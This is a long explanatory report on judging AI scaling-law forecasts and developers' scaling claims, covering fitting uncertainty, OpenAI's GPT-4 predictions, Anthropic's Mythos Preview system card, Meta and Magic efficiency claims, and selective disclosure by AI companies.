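The real data came from four scaling ladders: DeepMind's Chinchilla study (123 runs recovered from charts), Llama 3 (133 runs, also from a chart), an Apple study (149 runs) and Delphi, an open suite of models (81 runs). For each ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei ran DeepMind's fitting procedure from 3,125 starting points, then searched for other parameter values that fitted the runs at least as well as the procedure's result. At 300 times the largest run, with 20 tokens per parameter, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss.

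Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 14 in 1.6 years and by a factor of 146 in 3.1 years. Developers do extrapolate this far. Three hundred times the compute of the largest run in the Chinchilla ladder is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, about one and a half times what Chinchilla used. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest run in the Llama 3 ladder.

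Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard procedure returned fits with errors 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum, and fewer alternatives could have matched a better fit. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search that may have missed the most extreme alternatives, so the true ranges for the same error limit are at least as wide as those they found. In their demonstration, computing guaranteed bounds took under a minute each for the three-parameter law but exceeded their limit on computing for the five-parameter law. It is therefore unknown how much of the 14- to 146-fold spread would remain after perfect optimisation.

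The range of near-optimal forecasts also has no probability attached, so it is not a confidence interval. It is calculated as if the observed losses were exact, although each comes from a single training run that would have ended with a slightly different loss under another random seed. A forecaster needs a bootstrap to allow for this noise, but still needs the range, because a bootstrap keeps only one fit from each resample and can miss others that are just as good.

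### Why a parabola misses the lowest point

DeepMind's second approach avoids the five-parameter search by fitting a parabola to each IsoFLOP profile. The bias that Czech and colleagues found in it, even without noise, comes from the lopsided shape of the valley. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size for the budget. Chinchilla's formula then becomes

L = E + P·e^(-αw) + Q·e^(βw),

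where P and Q are the penalties for limited size and limited data at the best size. The exponent α governs how steeply the loss rises for models that are too small, and β does the same for models that are too large. With DeepMind's printed exponents, a model eight times too small ends up about 9 per cent further above the minimum loss than a model eight times too large.

A parabola is symmetrical, so when it is fitted to a lopsided curve, its lowest point moves towards the flatter side. Here, the recommended model is therefore slightly too large and trained on too few tokens. The shift is the same at every budget if the runs cover the same range of sizes relative to the best size. The exponent for the best model size is then correct, but every recommended size is too large by the same factor.

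Badly placed runs can cause larger errors. A developer has to guess the best model size before choosing which models to train. If the guess drifts away from the best size as budgets grow, the fitted exponent is also wrong, and the error grows with extrapolation. In simulations with a threefold drift and exponents that differed by a factor of three, the recommended number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP was off by up to 35 per cent. Czech and colleagues see signs of off-centre ranges of model sizes in the charts published by DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

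The parabolas would waste 6.5 per cent of the Llama 3 budget, which is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about four times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The lopsided valley explains little of this waste, because the two exponents for Llama 3 are nearly equal. When Czech and colleagues simulated data from the fitted Llama 3 formula with drifting ranges, the waste was only 0.2 per cent. Removing the badly centred and nearly flat profiles almost eliminated the waste for Llama 3, but on the Chinchilla data it only reduced the waste from 37.9 to 12.5 per cent.

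These percentages measure the distance from the direct fit, on the assumption that its formula is correct. Czech and colleagues did not train a model to test which estimate was better. Mlodozeniec and Frei's results for Llama 3, which come from the same recovered data, show that direct fits can also leave a lot of uncertainty.

Ordinary regression can at least make the direct fit less dependent on its starting point. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so regression finds the best values of those three and leaves only α and β to search for. Czech and colleagues recommend this method, which requires minimising squared errors in the loss itself. DeepMind had used the logarithm of the loss, which Mlodozeniec and Frei report, from informal experience, gives better extrapolations, but neither choice removes the ambiguity in the data.

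The choice of error measure affects some results more than others. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs with three error measures. E ranged from 1.83 to 1.91 and β from 0.41 to 0.46, but the exponent for the best model size stayed between 0.557 and 0.567. Advice on how to divide a compute budget can therefore be more reliable than a forecast of the loss, even when both come from the same fit.

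### What published studies leave out

Readers can measure this uncertainty only if a study provides enough detail to repeat the fit. *(Mis)Fitting* checked 51 papers, 45 of which state a quantified scaling law. It found that 40 describe how the models were trained, 36 define the variables in the equation, 29 describe the evaluation, and 28 describe how the curve was fitted. Only 17 provide the scores or the saved models. Analysis code is available for 19, but the survey's text gives the total as 42 papers and its summary table gives it as 51.

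Most of the papers that state how many data points they used had fewer than 50. Most papers report no meaningful test of their scaling law, and the ones that do report a test mainly check whether the law predicts the performance of larger models.

The survey team also fitted laws to three sets of runs, changing one decision at a time, and found that the result depended on which runs they included. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio above 10^22 FLOP was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. A ladder that covers a narrow range of ratios can therefore seem to confirm the ratio its designers assumed.

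### The minimum to demand

The survey's checklist has more than 20 questions, but according to the survey, no set of practices guarantees a good fit. The table reduces the checklist to the items a forecaster or regulator needs most and adds a response for when each is missing: fit the law again, widen the interval or limit the extrapolation.

| What to demand | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|
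| Size, tokens, compute and final loss of every run, as numbers | Recover them from a chart and allow for reading errors. If that is impossible, treat the law as an unverified claim. |
| The formula and all its parameters, unrounded | Refit if the data are available. Otherwise, vary the last printed digit and keep the full range of predictions. |
| What N, D and C include | Refit under each plausible definition and widen the interval to cover the results. |
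| Which runs the developer left out, and why | Refit with and without outliers and widen the interval. Runs that never appeared remain a separate risk. |
| Learning rate, warmup and batch size for each model size | Limit the extrapolation. A new fit can't correct for badly trained small models. |
| Error measure, optimiser, starting values and stopping rule | Refit with several choices of each and keep every result that fits about equally well. |
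| The text used to measure the loss | Do not compare the loss or E with another developer's. |
| Predicted and actual loss for a larger run that was not used in the fit | Refit without the largest runs and predict them. Be wary of extrapolating by a larger factor than this test covers. |

A forecaster can decide how far to extrapolate by calculating the range of predictions from near-optimal fits at increasing distances from the data and stopping when the range becomes too wide for the decision at hand. The two invented laws at the start of this section disagree by a factor of 1.6 in compute at 10 times the largest run, 3.8 at 300 times and 5.6 at 1,000 times. Suppose these laws were the extremes of the near-optimal set and compute grew fivefold a year. A forecaster who could tolerate a year of uncertainty from this source, or a factor of five in compute, could then extrapolate to about 700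 times the largest run.

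## Judging a developer's claim that it predicted performance from small runs

A forecaster needs the results of individual training runs to re-fit a scaling law. When a developer withholds them, outsiders have to judge the developer's own account of how well the law worked. The best-known example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes how OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

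### The loss prediction

To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to small models trained by the same methods. The predicted loss falls toward the irreducible loss c as compute C grows. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began and says it used no partial results from that run. OpenAI wrote that the formula predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", but gave no figure for the error.

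Excluding partial results from the target model's training run matters because they make its final performance much easier to predict. According to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, developers can save money by training the target model on about 30 per cent of its data and extrapolating its final performance.

It is less clear how far OpenAI extrapolated. It wrote that the small models used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4, which literally means that none was more than 10,000 times smaller, but it probably meant that the models behind the loss prediction used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The literal reading is unlikely because OpenAI used the same wording for its coding prediction, with 1,000 in place of 10,000, and according to the abstract, all the small models used no more than 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. Read literally, those two statements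 would mean that every model behind the coding prediction used exactly 1/1,000, and nobody can fit a curve to a single level of compute.

Extrapolating that far is a hard test. The two invented laws in the previous section nearly coincide on the small runs but give losses of 1.34 and 1.53 at 10,000 times the largest of those runs. A developer could publish the same chart whether it chose the right law before or after the large run, but only choosing it before would show that the developer understood how its models scale.

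### The prediction for coding problems

OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI's formula is

−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where E_P is the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. For each problem, one takes the logarithm of the pass rate, then averages the logarithms and reverses the sign. The result is zero if every attempt succeeds, and it rises as pass rates fall.

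For example, a model with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.1 on two problems scores (0.69 + 2.30)/2 = 1.50. If k were 0.1, a thousand times the compute would halve the score to 0.75 and raise the typical pass rate (the geometric mean) from 22 to 47 per cent.

The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the formula can't handle a problem that a model never solves. OpenAI therefore restricted it to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes abilities that appear only in larger models, the abilities a regulator would most want to know about in advance.

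OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, using smaller models' results to judge difficulty. The published chart covers only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It did not say how much worse. The easiest group might have seemed the safest to predict, since most models do well on easy problems.

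GPT-4 solved 67.0 per cent of HumanEval, but OpenAI published no prediction for the full benchmark. OpenAI said it had registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. It did not say where it had registered them.

### What an outsider would need

An outsider could read the points off OpenAI's charts and repeat the fits, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with DeepMind's chart. That would test the arithmetic. A fuller check would need five things that OpenAI did not publish:

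- The absolute compute of each run. The charts set GPT-4's compute to 1. This doesn't prevent anyone from estimating b and c, because changing the unit of compute changes only a. But it does prevent comparison with other developers' models or with a legal threshold in FLOP.
- The test data. Keeping the codebase private helps to keep it out of training sets, but it also means that outsiders can't measure the loss of any other model on the same text. OpenAI chose this measure partly because it tends to be less noisy than others, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of text.
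- The number of scaling ladders, formulas and test sets that OpenAI tried. A project whose aim was to make training predictable must have gone through some unsuccessful versions.
- The fitting code and the list of runs. MIT EECS reports that the number of models and the treatment of early training data both affect the accuracy of a fit. Its advice is to use about five models of different sizes and to discard data from the first 10 billion tokens.
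- Proof of the date. OpenAI could have published a cryptographic fingerprint of its prediction, a short code computed from the file, and released the file after training. Anyone could then have confirmed that nobody had changed the prediction in between.

OpenAI also withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

### What the results support and what readers took from them

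If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company predicted the loss on one body of code, using one training recipe, over a very large increase in compute. It also predicted pass rates on most of a coding test, with at least one noticeable miss. OpenAI's account is more specific than most developers' statements about scaling, and the company reported the miss voluntarily.

OpenAI's published forecasts of GPT-4's abilities cover a single benchmark, but readers have often described the achievement more broadly. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026), a paper on estimating what models can do at a given budget, cites the GPT-4 report as an example of using small runs to forecast "key training statistics and downstream benchmark behavior". That fairly describes OpenAI's goal, but OpenAI itself wrote that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models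 had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Researchers still disagree about whether test scores follow scaling laws. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. This law is close to OpenAI's formula, which makes OpenAI's HumanEval claim more plausible. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) questions whether such predictions work in general.

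Results like OpenAI's should raise a forecaster's confidence more in the narrow claim that loss on code is predictable than in the broad claim that abilities in general are predictable. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that OpenAI would have published its results with probability 0.8 if its loss on code was predictable and 0.2 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so confidence in the narrow claim rises from 50 to 80 per cent. For the broad claim, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.6, because a developer can usually find one test on which performance is predictable, even if abilities in general are not. Confidence then rises only from 50 to 57 per cent.

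### A claim about cause in the Mythos Preview system card

Developers also make claims about why their models improved, and these can be even harder to check. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to only a few partners. The card includes a capability index that combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index is a version of Epoch AI's, which measures the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale.

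Anthropic split the history of its best models at three points and compared the rate of improvement before and after each. The later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. The range is wide because few models lie on the trend line and few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue, so the comparison was not a scaling forecast.

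The cause of the jump mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed it, mainly because staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. It also argued that human research had produced the jump, since the people involved said in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

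The card states that external reviewers received more detail and refers to its section on external testing. That section names two testers, Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. It also describes an unpublished machine-learning task on which Mythos Preview found four of five key insights and the previous model found two. It does not report any reviewer's opinion on what caused the jump.

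Outsiders have found it easier to check how capable Mythos Preview is. The Decoder reported METR's estimate that the model could succeed about half the time on tasks that take people at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Epoch AI examined public evidence on the model's hacking abilities and found a major advance in exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Neither result shows whether people or AI systems were responsible for the model's capabilities.

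Outsiders can partly examine Anthropic's other arguments about the cause, and these have met objections. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research disputes the tenfold estimate. It calculates that if the staff estimate meant employees worked four times as fast, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, and an uplift of about 5.3 times would be enough to double it. Redwood also doubts that the true uplift was anywhere near four, and asks Anthropic to publish the survey's wording and let third parties review its calculations.

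Anthropic also argued that any acceleration visible in the trend would have come from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research replied that if weaker models had accelerated research, a stronger one should accelerate it more. These objections make the claim about what caused the jump more dependent on interviews that outsiders can't read, though they don't show that AI caused it.

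### What private reviewers can add

METR has published assessments of other Anthropic documents after seeing confidential material. For example, METR (2025) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. It found that the public reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that Anthropic had marked the redactions accurately. This gave readers of the public version an independent opinion on what was missing.

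A later review by METR (2026) was less favourable. It examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. One problem was a staff survey that had too few participants and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

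METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not support the claim about Mythos Preview. Reviews also depend on someone requesting them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

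### Two scaling claims from 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced a new model and a new training recipe. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and estimated that the recipe could reach a given level of performance with less than a tenth of the compute that its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, had needed. According to *Life After Llama*, a news report on the launch, Meta did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, or the training data and methods. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the comparison.

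Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) discloses much more. Magic, a company that develops coding models, claimed that its pretraining recipe was more than ten times as efficient as those of leading open models. It published the compute and loss of its own runs and compared them with models that anyone can download. It also explained how it counted parameters and had another company, Fireworks, confirm the measurements of the open models. It has not disclosed the size of its models, the number of tokens they were trained on or the test texts.

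Magic's figures allow some independent checks. Its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, was 48-fold on private code, 21-fold on mathematics papers and 127-fold on worked mathematics problems, so the gain depends heavily on the test.

The returns to compute also fell. On private code, the loss was 0.222 bits per byte at 1.12 × 10^22 FLOP, 0.202 at 1.58 × 10^23 and 0.194 at 1.63 × 10^24. The loss therefore fell by 0.017 per tenfold increase in compute over the first step and by 0.008 over the second. The improvement also roughly halved on Magic's research papers and mathematics problems. Some slowing is normal as a model approaches the irreducible loss, but a poor balance between parameters and data in the largest run could have the same effect. Outsiders would need the withheld model sizes and token counts to distinguish these causes.

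### A scale for grading claims

The following scale grades claims by how much of their evidence can be checked by people outside the company. A claim with a low grade may still be true.

| Grade | What is available | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: bare assertion | A statement without figures or a method | Consider the developer's record | Meta's statement that it is on a "predictable and efficient scaling trajectory" |
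| 1: reported finding | A result and a general method, with the evidence withheld | Look for inconsistencies and indirect evidence | Meta's tenfold saving; Anthropic on the cause of the Mythos Preview jump |
| 2: specified prediction | The formula, the test and the stated timing, usually with a chart | Re-fit the visible points and see what the developer left out | OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 |
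| 3: measured comparison | Compute and losses as numbers, alongside models that anyone can test | Recalculate trends and test the public models on other text | Magic's efficiency claim |
| 4: independently reviewed claim | A published verdict from reviewers who saw private evidence | Judge the reviewers' reasons, access and independence | METR on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report |
| 5: rerunnable forecast | A dated prediction, followed by the runs, test data and code | Repeat the fit and the test | None of the claims in this section; open-model projects can reach it |

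The Mythos Preview claim would move from grade 1 to grade 4 if the reviewers who received the extra detail published their opinion of it. Grade 4 means that a competent outsider has looked at the evidence, but not necessarily approved of it. METR, for example, criticized the February report.

Magic's claim ranks above OpenAI's because more of the data behind it are public. But if OpenAI's dates are right, its claim is stronger evidence of an ability to forecast, because Magic did not claim to have predicted the loss of its largest run in advance. Readers should therefore check what each claim is about before comparing grades.

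### Whether success and investment count as evidence

Developers can answer that their models and their spending are evidence. OpenAI said that a run as large as GPT-4 was too large to tune by trial and error, so it needed methods that behaved predictably. GPT-4 then scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3.5. Meta presented Muse Spark's results as proof that its approach "is scaling effectively", and pointed to the larger models it was developing and to investments such as the Hyperion data centre. Developers can argue that a company would not risk so much money on a trend it had not checked carefully.

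Spending is costly, so it reveals more about what a company's managers believe than a launch post does. A good model also shows that the training run didn't fail badly. But a company may build data centres to serve existing customers or keep up with competitors, even if it expects returns to scale to fall, and a model can be excellent without having matched any prediction.

Developers have also invested heavily in recipes they later found wasteful. DeepMind discovered this about Gopher's recipe when it trained Chinchilla. Meta invested heavily in the recipe behind Llama 4 Maverick, which used over ten times as much compute as it needed to if Meta's tenfold figure for Muse Spark is right.

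## Allowing for results that developers choose not to publish

Publication bias is the tendency for published results to look better than the full set of results, because successes are more likely to be published than failures. In universities it is often unintentional, as journals prefer positive findings and researchers don't bother to write up unsuccessful experiments. Selective disclosure is more deliberate, since someone decides what to publish based on the results.

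AI companies have reasons to publish selectively that most academics don't. A good training recipe is worth more to a developer if competitors don't have it, and announcing that returns to scale were falling could make it harder to raise money from investors. Few formal rules govern what companies say about scaling. Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, points out that private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't even have to publish audited accounts. There is also no registry of training runs, so outsiders can't count unpublished tests the way medical researchers can count many unpublished drug trials.

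### What a selected success is worth

Suppose that each test of a scaling law succeeds with probability 0.9 if the law holds and 0.4 if it doesn't (all the probabilities here are invented). A developer registers one test in advance, and it succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, so a forecaster who thought the law had a 50 per cent chance of holding should raise that to 69 per cent.

Now suppose the developer runs five tests in private and publishes a success whenever it has one. If the law holds, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.1^5 = 0.99999. If it doesn't, the probability is still 1 − 0.6^5 = 0.922. The ratio falls to 1.08, so the forecaster should move only to 52 per cent, although the published chart might look the same.

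| Tests run in private | Likelihood ratio of one published success | Belief, starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 69 per cent |
| 2 | 1.55 | 61 per cent |
| 3 | 1.27 | 56 per cent |
| 5 | 1.08 | 52 per cent |
| 10 | 1.01 | 50 per cent |

Forecasters seldom know how many tests a developer ran. Someone who thinks one test and five tests are equally likely should average the probabilities, which gives 0.95 if the law holds and 0.66 if it doesn't. The ratio is then 1.44, and the belief is 59 per cent. The table assumes the tests are independent. Tests on the same scaling ladder tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, five tests would provide the same evidence as one.

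Several published successes are better evidence than one, even when the developer selects which results to publish. If the developer publishes three successes whenever at least three of its five tests succeed, the ratio is 3.1 and the resulting belief is 76 per cent. A reader who ignored this selection would calculate a ratio of 2.25³ = 11.4 and a belief of 92 per cent.

The full record could change the forecaster's belief much more, in either direction. Four successes out of five would justify a belief of 81 per cent, but three out of five would lower it to 24 per cent. In this example one failure outweighs two successes, so a forecaster should ask how many tests the developer ran before considering how well the published one went.

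### Why withheld news can be bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies can't gain by hiding poor results. Suppose every developer has scored how well its scaling law works from 0 to 100. Outsiders consider every score equally likely, and nobody can lie about a score. If all the developers stayed silent, outsiders would assume a score of 50, so any developer with a higher score would gain by publishing. The remaining developers would then average 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This continues until every developer with a score above 0 has reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling, and it implies that outsiders should assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

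The argument is weaker if publishing gives away something valuable, for example to competitors, as Robert Verrecchia showed with a model in 1983. If a developer loses the equivalent of 20 points by publishing, only developers with scores above 40 publish, and the rest average 20. If the loss is 50 points or more, nobody publishes, and outsiders' estimate of a developer's score stays at 50.

It also weakens if outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that three quarters of developers have measured theirs. Developers with scores below 33 can then stay silent and pass for developers without a result. Half of the silent developers are hiding a poor score and the rest haven't measured one, so outsiders should assume that silent developers would score 33 on average.

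Both complications apply to scaling evidence, but not equally to every claim. Frontier developers almost certainly fit scaling laws for loss before a very expensive run, so when they publish none, it is probably because publishing would put them at a disadvantage. It is much harder to guess whether a developer has tested a law for one particular ability, such as finding software flaws, and a developer that publishes nothing about it could just not have tried.

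Unravelling also needs an audience that thinks less of companies that stay silent, and AI investors may not. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* describes a July 2026 preprint by a team including John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research. The team examined 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion and found that 166 had never taken the leading role in a research paper. The correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, practically zero.

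The study is a poor guide to openness in general. Xu Yue (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, notes that the study did not count the blog posts and technical reports in which many AI companies announce their work. It also covered only private companies, which leaves out Google and Meta. But it suggests that investors rarely punish a company for not publishing, and Xu's interviews suggest that publishing brings few rewards. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals, where patents can protect a published discovery. Google patented parts of the transformer, which it published in 2017, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist, says nobody pays Google for it.

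### Reading silence with a likelihood ratio

When a developer doesn't publish a result, a forecaster can treat that as evidence by estimating how probable it would be if the scaling law held and if it didn't. Both estimates depend mostly on what the developer usually publishes.

| Developer | Publishes if the law holds | Publishes if it fails | Likelihood ratio of silence | Belief after silence, starting from 50 per cent |
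|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually publishes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 13 per cent |
| Silent by habit | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 49 per cent |
| Guards its best recipes | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 57 per cent |

If a developer that usually publishes its results doesn't publish one, that is a strong warning that the result was poor. The same omission by a developer that hardly ever publishes should change a forecaster's estimate by about one percentage point. An unpublished result is mildly encouraging when the developer keeps its best training methods secret, because such a developer has more to lose by publishing a good result than a mediocre one.

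When a developer that used to publish stops, its silence is harder to interpret, because it may have begun to keep everything secret. Suppose the forecaster already thought there was an 80 per cent chance of such a change, whether or not the law holds, and a 20 per cent chance that the old habits continued. The first two rows of the table then give silence a probability of 0.78 if the law holds and 0.92 if it doesn't. The forecaster's belief that the law holds falls to 46 per cent, a much smaller drop than the fall to 13 per cent for a developer known to have kept its old habits. Checking whether the developer has stopped publishing about everything or only about scaling is therefore worthwhile.

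### What developers publish in practice

Disclosure about compute has also declined. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that companies satisfied 17 per cent of its compute items in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2024. Wan and colleagues put the average for 2025 at 26 per cent, though changes to the index may account for part of the fall. The 2025 edition, the third, was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered the index in October 2026.

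Only IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, disclosed both the compute of the final training run and the total including experiments. Developers were least open about the models that probably took the most compute to train, so outsiders know least about the runs that would test a scaling law hardest.

IBM also disclosed how much it spent on work before a published result, which developers rarely do. It spent about $2 million on the final pretraining run of its Granite 3 8B model and another $2 million on hyperparameter searches, the trial runs that developers use to choose training settings. A search of that size could include many unpublished attempts. Not all companies search so heavily. Writer estimated that research and development took about $1.5 million of a total of $7–8 million.

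Disclosures about finished models also tend to favour the companies that make them. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published tests of what their models can do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a product, while a published risk can lead to lawsuits. Companies may also have run fewer risk tests, so the gap does not prove that they hid unfavourable results.

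The most direct accounts of withheld results come from an April 2025 Financial Times report on Google DeepMind. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, says the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. The scientists also said that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

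That last claim describes selective disclosure in the strict sense, but it rests on accounts from insiders and concerns research papers in general rather than scaling fits. The scientists also said that DeepMind had withheld research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and the embargo was meant to protect important advances. DeepMind therefore seems to have withheld results that were favorable to Google as well as unfavorable ones.

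Companies may also influence what outside reviewers publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they feared that the findings could reveal trade secrets. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which summarises the Reuters investigation, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on an incident involving AI agents and removed non-public information, but the researchers said that their main conclusions had survived. Some critical verdicts are published, as METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows. A forecaster should still find out whether the company had a right of approval before treating a favourable review as independent.

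### Scaling failures that researchers have published

Researchers outside the leading companies have published many negative results about scaling, mostly concerning abilities rather than loss. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organisers, McKenzie and colleagues, described 11 such tasks in 2023. On one of them, Hindsight Neglect, GPT-4 reversed the decline seen in earlier models. Because the contest paid for failures, it selected for them, just as a marketing department selects for successes. The prize therefore shows that inverse scaling exists, but not how common it is.

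Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Performance on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly enough to fit a simple law relating performance to loss. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

This re-analysis was possible because data were available for all 46 tasks. If a developer had the same results and showed only five of the 18 well-behaved tasks, its chart would look like strong evidence of predictability. Five tasks drawn at random from the 46 would all be well-behaved about once in 160 attempts, but a developer that picked which tasks to show could produce such a chart every time.

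Lourie and colleagues also found that the result can depend on the set-up. They compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and another one, and three showed clearly different trends. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean scaling law in one study but not in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer that tries several set-ups can therefore get a clean trend without fabricating data.

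The 39 per cent figure shouldn't be applied directly to frontier models. It comes from existing public data, and Lourie and colleagues expect better methods may make scaling on such tasks more predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise calls the record of scaling laws for abilities mixed, but cites evidence that loss tracks ability as long as the training data stay the same. Outsiders can rarely check that condition, because few developers disclose their data.

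None of Gadre's 46 tasks required a model to write out its own solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested such tasks using school and competition mathematics problems. Pythia was the only public model family they found with known token counts and enough saved models across a wide enough range of compute. Forecasts based on compute became reliable only when the largest model in the fit had used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. That is a much shorter extrapolation than the thousandfold one OpenAI reported for GPT-4's coding results. OpenAI may have had better methods or an easier test, or it may have published its best case, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

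### How strong the case for bias is

Nobody has published a comparison between a frontier developer's complete record of scaling tests and the results it made public. The view that published scaling results are too favourable is therefore an inference from incentives, gaps in disclosure and insiders' accounts. The size of any bias is unknown, and where companies hide their best recipes, the published results could even be less favourable than the full record.

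Developers can reply that they stake money on their own scaling laws, so they have good reason to get the private analysis right. This is a reason to trust a scaling law that a developer uses for planning more than one it only advertises, but a developer with accurate private results can still publish them selectively. If it discovers a failure, it can change its plans without telling anyone. The financial incentive also applies mainly to predictions that affect the training budget, such as the final loss and the best model size, and much less to whether outsiders can forecast a particular ability.

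The argument therefore belongs in the forecaster's starting belief, before any published result. Someone who finds it convincing might begin at 70 per cent instead of 50. One success selected from five private tests has a ratio of 1.08, so it would then raise the belief only to 72 per cent. The starting belief already allows for the company's spending, so a new data centre announced with the result is no reason to raise the figure again.

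## Allowing for the gap between published scaling laws and current training practice

A fully published scaling law can be correct and still describe a way of training that developers no longer use. The OpenAI and DeepMind laws cover dense models trained on about one pass through web text, with no further training. Today's frontier models probably differ in all these respects. Some of the changes alter only a constant in the law, which has the same effect as a fixed increase or decrease in compute. Others alter an exponent, so the error grows the further a forecaster extrapolates, and some require a different formula.

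### Small models trained for longer

The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget, but a developer also pays for every answer the model gives. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so smaller models are cheaper to run. For this reason, developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call over-training.

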